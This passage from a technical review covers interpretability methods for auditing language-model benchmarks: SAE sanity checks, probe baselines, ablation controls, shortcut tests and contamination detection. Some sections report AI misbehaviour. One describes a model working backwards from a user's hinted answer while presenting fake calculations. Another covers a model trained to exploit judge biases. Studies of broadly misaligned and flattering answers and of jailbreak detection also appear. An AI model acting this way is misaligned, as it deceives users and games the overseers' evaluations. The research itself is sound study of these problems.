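A feature can also be more specific than its label suggests. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature for mentions of living rooms that identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly but didn't fire on the French translation. Another feature was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" but was an excellent detector of places in Italy. A search for relevant labels would have missed it.

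### Comparing with random dictionaries

Even an accurate label doesn't show that training found something the model uses. With enough random directions, some will fire on texts that share a theme. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well dictionaries score when part of them is random. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features each, and compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

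- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns when each feature fires.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary training on every measure. A language model given only the labels predicted where the features fired with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for ordinary training. But the soft-frozen constraint still lets directions change substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can set that component freely. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

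The fully frozen versions are therefore a better test, and their results were mixed. Using the best single feature for each concept, the frozen decoder detected concepts such as a text's language with 70% accuracy, the same as ordinary training, and the frozen encoder with 65%. Both frozen versions explained about 60% of the variance in reconstruction, compared with 85% for ordinary training. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had labels that scored above 70%.

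Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

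In an audit, comparing SAE features with random directions takes little compute, because a feature table needs only the encoder. The auditor can draw 65,536 random directions, set each one's threshold so that it fires about as often as a real feature, and run the same search for links with the score. If the best random direction predicts failure as well as the best SAE feature, the search probably found that feature's link only because there were so many columns to choose from.

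### Comparing with probes and text classifiers

A real finding may still be detectable without an SAE. The natural comparison is a linear probe trained on the raw activations with the same items and labels. Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, mostly using Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods on the raw activations.

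The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the existing baselines would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no average improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test texts differed from the training texts, logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

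The study shows how a weak baseline can make SAEs look useful. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens but the baselines still used only the last token, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole text. An auditor who builds a table from maximum activations should therefore give the baseline probe access to every token too.

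The probes could also reproduce some findings that came from reading feature labels. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an SAE feature for full stops and other punctuation separated the classes fairly well. The researchers looked at the texts and found that the AI-written ones more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they ran the logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation.

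Detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, gives a similar result. Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* compared eight detection methods on six datasets. The scores below are the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Probe on raw activations | Probe on SAE features |
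|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman attributes the gap to SAE training, which favours high-variance directions and can lose lower-variance ones that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The score for Llama 3.1 8B is worse than guessing, so something else probably went wrong there too. Rahman proposes detecting unsafe prompts with a probe on raw activations and using SAE features only to explain the prompts it flags. In 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active features had a safety-related label. That figure would be more informative alongside the share for harmless prompts, which may also activate such features.

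A plain text classifier is the other baseline to try, because it doesn't use the tested model. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a classifier built on a fine-tuned text encoder reached about 94% and 96% accuracy on two jailbreak datasets and 82% on a third. These results aren't directly comparable with Rahman's scores, but they show how much can be predicted from the text alone. If a text classifier predicts a model's failures as well as the features do, the features aren't yet evidence of anything specific to that model.

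*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers at catching jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Probes also need much less compute. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion.

However, linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). If a probe and a feature give different results on unusual items, the auditor should read those items before deciding which to trust.

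### Where sparse features did better

Kantamneni and colleagues found one clear advantage for SAEs in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A feature that fired on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the official labels, and many of the disputed sentences looked ungrammatical. Three language models labelled 1,000 sentences, and their majority label differed from the official one in 25% of cases. On these sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations. This is probably because the more flexible probes learned some of the labelling mistakes. An auditor could use such a feature to look for wrong answer keys, although logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences.

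Results from other areas are also more favourable. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers based on SAE features generalised better to unfamiliar images than classifiers based on the original embeddings, except when the embeddings came from a ResNet, an older type of image model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that changing SAE features protected models from jailbreaks better than alternative methods, even when the attack reworded the harmful request. This is compatible with Rahman's result, because a feature that detects attacks poorly could still be useful for changing the model's response.

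### Training the dictionary again

SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations can produce different features. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, who found that only 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama 3 8B. If a finding depends on one of the other 70%, an auditor using an SAE from another run might never see it.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict matching method based on Paulo and Belrose's. The method pairs the features of two dictionaries one-to-one twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are above 0.7.

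Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a dictionary similar to a top-k SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched features was 2.2% with 5 million tokens, 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3% over the same range. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with less training data, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features would recur.

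These percentages may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that the researchers show, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. A loose match also isn't enough to establish that two features represent the same thing. In one of the pairs, the features had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, but the label was about medical topics in the smaller dictionary and about mathematical expressions and code in the reference dictionary.

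Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the spaces spanned by groups of features mostly recur across runs, even when the individual features don't. For example, one run might split "percentages" into discounts and interest rates, while another splits it into word problems and tables. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

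For an audit, whether a finding recurs matters more than whether the same feature direction does. The auditor can repeat the search with a second dictionary for the same layer, such as the one with the other sparsity setting in *Qwen-Scope*, and look for a feature that fires on roughly the same items. If none exists, the auditor can train a linear probe on the property to test whether the model represents it at all. If the probe also fails, it would be safer to drop the finding.

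### Why the most important features can be the least stable

Delisle and Tan found that in seven of ten models, the features that affected the model most were less likely than random features to recur across training runs. They ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

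The cause is the extremely large activations that put most of the variance along a single direction. A top-k SAE can rebuild this direction from many different sets of features. Suppose the large activation is $(10, 0)$. One run might learn the directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ and use both at 6.25:

$$6.25\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 6.25\,(0.8,\,-0.6) = (10,\,0)$$

Another run might use $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. Both reconstructions are perfect because the second coordinates cancel. Ablating the first feature in the equation leaves $(5, -3.75)$, which includes a −3.75 that was not in the original activation. This addition makes the model's predictions worse, regardless of the feature's label.

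Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. They also added an L1 penalty, which is smaller for a single feature pointing along $(10, 0)$, with a value of 10, than for the pair, whose values total 12.5. In GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

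Their main fix is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Someone using a public dictionary can't retrain it so easily. They can instead exclude any feature from the ranking if its direction has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with the dominant one. This excluded less than 4% of features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred.

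The repair makes the ranking more trustworthy but doesn't make the whole dictionary more stable, since the share of all features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. It also matters less for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where about 90% of the top features already recurred without it.

### Comparing ablation with matched controls

If a feature has passed the other checks, the auditor can ablate it and rescore the model to test whether the model uses it to choose answers. A large drop in the score isn't enough to show this, because removing any sizeable component gives later layers activations unlike those they were trained on. The model may then process the question incorrectly or stop answering in the required format, which lowers its score even if it never used the feature to choose an answer.

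Ma and colleagues' steering experiment probably shows this kind of damage. They strengthened three supposed reasoning features, one at a time, in Gemma 3 12B and tested the model on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The score fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Guessing would give 25%, so the two lowest scores suggest that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

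To measure general damage, the auditor can ablate other features that resemble the suspected one. These controls should come from the same layer, fire on about as many of the test items' tokens and remove a vector of about the same length. Features picked at random would rarely fire on the test items, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would probably understate the damage, because the model may be less sensitive to it than to directions that its activations normally use. In models with a dominant direction, neither the suspected feature nor its controls should be close to that direction.

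Suppose that ablating a "longest option" feature lowers a model's physics score from 80% to 71%. If ablating 100 matched control features one at a time lowers it to 72% on average, the result is no evidence that option length matters. If the controls lower it to 79% on average and none takes it below 76%, the drop is specific to the suspected feature. If the suspected feature were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 101 chance of having the largest effect. An auditor who ablates several suspected features needs to correct for the number tested, which requires more controls.

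The model's performance on unrelated text is a useful second measure. If the ablation makes the model much worse at predicting ordinary web pages, the damage isn't limited to the test. The pattern of errors on the test also helps show whether the effect is specific. If the ablation removes only a cue for option length, the model should do worse on questions where the longest option is right, and no worse, or even better, on questions where it is wrong.

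The choice of replacement value can also matter. Setting a feature to zero may create an activation the model would rarely produce, so Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each active value with another value the feature takes when it fires. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 features under this method recurred in another run, even without the repair, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. If zeroing and replacement give very different results, the effect probably depends more on how the auditor intervened than on what the feature represents.

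A specific effect still doesn't prove that training found a natural unit of the model's computation. Korznikov and colleagues used feature values from one city to change Gemma 2 2B's output about another, for example, placing Paris in Japan but keeping its language as French. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this task, and dictionaries with random decoder directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. The edits could use many features at once, and a large enough set of random directions can approximate most changes.

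Ablating a feature can also have no effect even when the model relies on the concept it represents. If the dictionary has split "longest option" into several features, ablating one may leave the model able to answer as before using the others. The auditor can then ablate the whole group, using matched groups of the same size as controls.

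## Testing whether answers rest on a shortcut

If a model tends to pick the longest option, ablating its "longest option" feature should lower accuracy on questions where that option is right and raise it on the others. These effects can nearly cancel in the total score, so an auditor has to score the two groups of questions separately.

### Splitting the items by cue

The test starts with a list of cues that might reveal the right answer. In a multiple-choice benchmark, these could be an option's position, its length, words such as "always", or the names in the question. Each cue needs a rule that a script can apply without running the model, such as "choose the option with the most characters". The rule divides the items into those where it picks the right answer and those where it picks a wrong one. If length were unrelated to correctness, the longest of four options would be right about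 25% of the time.

In an invented test of 1,000 items, the longest option is right on 600. The auditor finds the features that track option length, ablates them and scores the model again:

| | Cue helps (600 items) | Cue misleads (400 items) | Gap | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 73% |
| After ablation | 72% | 68% | 4 points | 70.4% |

The model loses 78 right answers in the first group and gains 52 in the second, so the total falls by only 2.6 points. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that option length hardly matters. The remaining 4-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3 points with groups of this size. Ablating matched random features leaves the gap at 29 points, which rules out general damage to the model as the explanation for the smaller gap.

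The original 30-point gap is weak evidence of a shortcut by itself, because questions with a long correct option might just be easier. Many of them might ask for textbook definitions, for example. If so, most of the gap would remain after the ablation.

The gap would also close if the ablation left the model guessing, because both groups would then score 25%. The rise from 55% to 68% on the misleading items is therefore the most informative result in the table, since damaging a model rarely makes it more accurate. A rise from 10% to 25% would be weaker evidence, because guessing alone could produce it. The auditor should also check that the newly correct answers came from questions where the model had previously picked the longest option.

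For some cues, editing the items is simpler than ablating features. The system in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions about research papers, got 42 of 50 multiple-choice questions right. It chose A and B 8 times each, C 12 times and D 22 times. The developers suspected a position bias, so they asked each question in three versions, with the option texts in the original order, reversed and rotated, and took a majority vote. On a separate set of questions, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%.

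This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only two answers changed. The answer key may also favour D, since the system made only eight mistakes and so at least 14 of its 22 choices of D were correct. D was also the last option in all three versions, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the last position. Printing the letters in a different order would separate the two.

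Reordering options or evening out their lengths requires no SAE and works on closed models, so it makes sense to try these edits first. Ablation is more useful for cues that are hard to edit without changing the question, such as formal wording, and for cues nobody thought to list. Neither test covers answers the model recalls from training, which may not depend on any cue.

### Estimating each feature's effect on the answer

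To rank features by their influence on the model's choice, the auditor first needs a number for that choice. On the misleading items, a natural one is the model's preference for the longest option over the correct one:

$$m = \log p(\text{longest option}) - \log p(\text{correct option})$$

The effect of feature $i$ is the change in $m$ when the auditor sets the feature's value $z_i$ to zero. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every active feature on every token. With 1,000 items of 200 tokens and 50 active features per token, that is 10 million runs. Attribution estimates all the effects for an item from one forward pass and one backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients):

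$$m(z_i = 0) - m \approx -z_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

The gradient is the change in $m$ per unit of the feature, and $z_i$ is how far ablation would move the feature. If a feature has a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, ablating it should lower $m$ by about 0.6, which cuts the odds of the longest option against the correct one by 45%. The auditor then sums a feature's estimates over the tokens of each item and averages these sums over the items.

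The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature falls to zero. Suppose $m$ depends on the feature through an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the feature has a value of 6. The curve is nearly flat there, so attribution predicts a fall of 0.015, while the true fall is about 0.50. Integrated gradients, which takes more computation, averages the gradient over several values of the feature between zero and its actual value. With ten evenly spaced values starting at zero, it predicts a fall of 0.57.

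Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared the approximations on Pythia-70M. The simple version was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it in their experiments.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tested at OpenAI whether attribution finds influential features at a larger scale, typically using a dictionary of two million features. One model, fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by the difference in attribution between the two. They then steered with each of the top 100 features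 and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

Compared with the 100 features that differed most in activation, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the model's behaviour, and the average change was larger. A second experiment, using 148 pairs of answers that did or didn't inappropriately validate a user's beliefs, had the same result. However, the activation ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared two answers from one model, so some of attribution's advantage may come from the closer pairing.

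The same feature ranked first in both experiments. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%, but the texts that activated it most were long political arguments. Someone searching the feature labels for "misaligned" or "flattery" would probably have missed it.

Multiple-choice questions provide such pairs without sampling, because the auditor can compare the longest option with the correct one on the same prompt. Taking the difference also removes features that merely make the model answer with a letter.

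This ranking also needs to exclude features close to the direction of extremely large activations. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that excluding them cut the average effect of ablating a top-50 feature from 0.097 to 0.013 nats of prediction loss, though in Gemma 2 9B the effect fell only from 0.018 to 0.015. The auditor can then confirm the top candidates by ablating them, ideally on items not used for the ranking.

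### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The practice of finding the features behind a shortcut and ablating them goes back to an experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

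The researchers used attribution to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. They inspected each one by hand, reading the web texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed most when it was ablated. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and ablated all 55. They call the method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming.

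The paper reports how often the classifier's output matched each person's profession ($P$) and gender ($G$). Because the four test groups are the same size, these figures also give the cue split. In percentages, accuracy is $P+G-50$ where gender helps and $P-G+50$ where it misleads:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender helps | Gender misleads | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
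| Original | 61.9 | 99.3 | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5 | 92.5 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.1 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using the balanced data | 88.5 | 92.8 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 91.9 |

Removing the 55 features narrowed the gap from about 75 points to 8. Accuracy fell by 7 points where gender helped and rose by 60 where it misled, which general damage couldn't explain. Removing the hand-picked features also worked as well overall as removing features chosen with the help of the balanced data, and better on the worst group. The researchers planned to repeat the selection with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

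The researchers could choose what to remove without any biographies of male nurses or female professors. This is useful for a benchmark audit because some benchmarks have very few items on which a cue misleads. But the researchers still needed such biographies to measure whether the removal worked.

The experiment may have been too easy to show that the method works in general. A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, repeated it with only the ten features found right after the embedding layer. That layer turns tokens into vectors before any other processing, so its features can reflect little more than individual tokens such as "she". Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were ablated.

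The critique tested an even simpler fix, which was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train a new classifier on the biased data. Using activations from layer 1, this classifier matched SHIFT with retraining, reaching 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. With layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, overall accuracy was 86.5%. The critique concludes that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT but leaves open whether SHIFT works on harder problems.

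Deleting words requires knowing which words to delete, whereas reading 67 features might reveal a cue that nobody suspected. The biographies couldn't test this, because gender is the first cue anyone would suspect in a dataset of male professors and female nurses. Removing only the 45 later features raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, which is somewhat better evidence. Chanin found that the spurious-correlation score SAEBench derived from this experiment is too unreliable to add support.

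### When the model falls back on another shortcut

Removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee the model will use the intended ability. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) found a case where the model did something worse. They gave the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to assign a race, gender or education level to each. They treated matching a name to a race or gender as legitimate recognition, but matching a profession to either as stereotyping.

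Bias was measured as the distance between the model's answers for professions and a reference distribution. The reference was an even split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. The top 100 features in each layer were then ablated, chosen either by attribution or by correlation with the demographic category.

Choosing features by attribution worked fairly well for race. Ablating the features that mattered for matching names to races cut the bias for professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. The equivalent ablation for gender cut bias by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy on names. Choosing features by correlation could work much worse, and in one case it lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% with little reduction in racial bias.

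For education, the results were reversed. Ablating the attribution features increased bias by 75.5%, while ablating the correlated ones reduced it by 30.7%. Without the attribution features, the model assigned a bachelor's degree to almost every profession. For teachers, for example, its answers went from a mix of education levels to only bachelor's degrees. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse" because the model falls back on an answer that was common in its training data.

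The results for race and gender need some caution because random answers would also split almost evenly, so a damaged model could look less biased. The model lost little accuracy on names, which makes this explanation less likely, but damage could affect one task more than the other. Ablating matched random features would help test whether damage explains the results.

A model under audit might similarly choose option A whenever it can't detect length. The gap for length would close, but a new gap would open between questions where A is right and those where it is wrong. The auditor can check for this by counting how often the model picks each option before and after the ablation, and repeating the split for every cue on the list.

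The labels of the ablated features also show why a list of cues is rarely complete. The top attribution features mostly fired on formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language rather than on explicit mentions of race, gender or education.

### Tracing a single answer

A cue split gives averages over hundreds of items, so it can't establish whether the model used the cue on a particular question. An attribution graph is meant to show this by mapping how features influence one another as the model produces a single answer. *Circuit Tracing*, from researchers at Anthropic, describes the method. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

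The researchers first built a replacement model that uses 30 million transcoder features in place of the MLPs. It copies the original model's attention patterns for the prompt and adds error terms for what the features fail to reproduce. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so they tested its predictions by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

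In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin", so the model seemed to work out the state first. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also had a shortcut, a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Both paths were active at the same time and favoured the right answer, so a test that classified the model as either reasoning or taking a shortcut would have been wrong either way.

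In another problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have got 4 by working the problem out by hand, and the model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the hint while presenting its steps as a calculation. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 made it less likely to write 0.8. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model taking the square root of 64.

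The researchers also changed the hint, in effect a small cue split. The model's working on the cosine problem consistently led to whatever answer the user suggested, while on the square-root problem it always reached the correct answer. This check needs no graph, so an auditor could run it on a closed model. The graph shows how the hint led to 0.8.

Most answers can't yet be traced this way. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of the mechanism. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that later work replicated the graphs in several models but also explained only a minority of prompts. At a rate of one in four, graphs would explain about 100 of the 400 misleading items in the invented physics test. Those 100 wouldn't be a random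 sample, so the auditor couldn't assume that the other 300 answers were produced the same way.

Graphs also can't explain why the model attended to the user's hint, because they take the attention patterns as given. This matters for shortcuts because a preference for the last option could work largely through attention. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites earlier research that traced some of models' bias towards particular option letters to specific attention heads. A graph might then show that the model used the content of option D without showing that the model attended to it because D came last.

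### Multiple-choice questions and judges

The classifier read biographies and Gemma labelled short lists, so neither experiment tested the method on a benchmark that developers normally report. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* comes closer by studying features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. It screens the features for artifacts, then uses ablation and steering to test whether they affect the model's preference between the correct and the wrong option. It also tests whether any correction still works reliably when the prompt format changes. An audit should include this check, because a feature for the letter D won't have the same role if the options are numbered.

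The same study cites evidence that models select the content of an answer before they convert it to a letter, so a cue could act at either stage. Option length probably affects the choice of content, while a preference for the letter D could affect only the conversion. An auditor with an SAE for just one layer might find one of these cues and miss the other, so the search is worth repeating in an earlier and a later layer.

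Position cues can also enter a benchmark when a language model writes the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that while a model was still writing a question, probes on its activations could predict where it would put the correct answer. Steering could change the position, but it sometimes also changed the question's meaning or produced options that didn't fit. Using a script to shuffle the options after the questions are written is safer.

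Developers often use a language model to grade answers to open-ended questions, and this judge may itself rely on a shortcut by giving higher scores to answers with headings and bullet points, regardless of their content. *SteerRM* (2026) applies SAEs to a similar problem in reward models, which score answers during training. Its method is to construct pairs of responses that differ in format or style, look for features that track the difference, and suppress those features when the reward model runs.

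Testing whether a judge model relies on formatting requires pairs of answers that people have already ranked, split into two groups. In one group, the better answer has more elaborate formatting, and in the other, the worse answer does. If suppressing the judge's format features makes it agree with people more often in the second group and barely reduces agreement in the first, the judge was relying on format. The features have to come from the judge's own activations, because the model that wrote the answers may not share its preference for formatting.

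A model can also learn to exploit a judge's preferences. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to do this, which often wrote a poem and then added a verse about the poem itself. Features related to the judges' biases were active when it added the verse, and suppressing them cut the verse's probability from about 48% to 12%. One of these features fired on all 100 chat-formatted prompts in a test, but on only one of the same prompts without the formatting. In a feature table built from chat prompts, it would fire on every item, so a search for features that fire more on some items than on others could easily miss it. Attribution could still find it, because it measures the feature's effect on each answer.

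## Testing for contamination and recalled answers

A model can also get an item right because it remembers the item from training. People often call such a model contaminated, but the word covers four claims that need different evidence:

- Exposure: the item, or a close variant, was in the training data.
- Recognition: the model processes the item differently because of that exposure.
- Recall: the model retrieved the answer from memory instead of working it out.
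- Inflation: the model scores higher on the benchmark than on new items of the same kind and difficulty.

A model may see a test item once among trillions of training tokens and retain nothing. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier work by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorised test items without using them to answer. A model may also recall answers it could have worked out anyway, in which case recall barely changes its score. Training on similar problems can inflate a score without any recall, by teaching the model the benchmark's format.

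Internal evidence is mainly useful for testing recognition and recall. An auditor needs the training data or the developer's records to establish exposure, and a comparison of scores to establish inflation. For example, some models score up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems written to match GSM8K, while frontier models show little or no drop. A drop doesn't establish its own cause, since the new problems might be harder in some way that nobody matched. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) similarly warns that its own score comparisons don't identify training contamination as the cause.

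Some models get better at maths when a training algorithm rewards their answers at random, but this isn't clear evidence of contamination either. Although some researchers attributed the gains to leaked test items, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetically generated problems that leaks can't fully explain.

Most contamination tests that use a model's internals rely on neurons, linear probes or layer-by-layer outputs instead of SAE features. There doesn't seem to be an established SAE test for leaked benchmark items, and the nearest SAE method is used to find harmful training data.

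### Shortcut neurons

Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, tried to remove the benefit a model gets from leaked test items by changing a small set of its neurons. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on sets of 25,000 examples, mostly general instructions. For the contaminated models, they mixed in 657 GSM8K test questions or GPT-4's paraphrases of them, once or five times. For the clean models, they mixed in GSM8K training questions or MATH problems, or used instructions alone.

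To find the relevant neurons, they ran a contaminated and a clean model on the same questions and measured how much each neuron's activation differed at the last token. They then tested neurons in groups of 512 by patching, which here means replacing their activations with those of the original model at every step of generation. With $a$ for accuracy before patching and $a'$ for accuracy after it, a group's score is:

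$$C = (a_{\text{contaminated}} - a'_{\text{contaminated}}) + 1 - (a_{\text{clean}} - a'_{\text{clean}})$$

The score is high if patching hurts the contaminated model but not the clean one. Zhu and colleagues kept the top 5,000 neurons, about 1.4% of those in Llama 2 7B. Patching them changed Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K test questions as follows:

| Added to the fine-tuning data | Before patching (%) | After patching (%) |
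|---|---|---|
| Test questions, once | 40.5 | 27.0 |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0 | 30.2 |
| Paraphrased test questions, five times | 46.5 | 26.8 |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| MATH problems | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| Nothing (instructions only) | 20.2 | 21.5 |

The contaminated models' scores fell to roughly the level of the clean models' scores. Part of this drop was expected, because the researchers chose neurons that lower a contaminated model's GSM8K score when patched. Patching the same neurons on another benchmark is a better test. The researchers leaked questions from MAWPS, another set of maths word problems, five times. Patching the neurons then cut the MAWPS score from 83.2% to 38.5%, while clean models' scores changed by less than 2 points.

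They also checked for general damage by testing the patched GSM8K models on other benchmarks. MMLU scores changed by at most 1.7 points, but MAWPS scores rose or fell by up to 5.4 points, so patching wasn't completely harmless.

The model trained on GSM8K's training questions never saw the test questions, yet patching lowered its score by 6.5 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to an advantage from knowing the benchmark's format. But the model had also learned some maths, and patching may have removed part of that. It scored 24.6% on a separate set of maths problems, compared with 16.7% for the original model. Under either explanation, a drop after patching doesn't show that a model has seen test items. The method also needs an earlier, clean version of the model to patch from, so it can't correct for items that leaked during pretraining.

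### How early an answer forms

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of recall in how an answer develops from layer to layer. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer to get a provisional prediction. Because it studies maths problems, it keeps only the probabilities of the ten digits and rescales them to sum to one.

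They recorded these probabilities at the position where the answer begins, along with the largest of them and their entropy, which is low when one digit has most of the probability. They added the change in each number since the previous layer, which gave 24 numbers per layer, and trained a small neural network to classify the sequence across all layers as contaminated or clean. The idea is that the model settles on a recalled answer early, whereas evidence for a calculated one builds up gradually.

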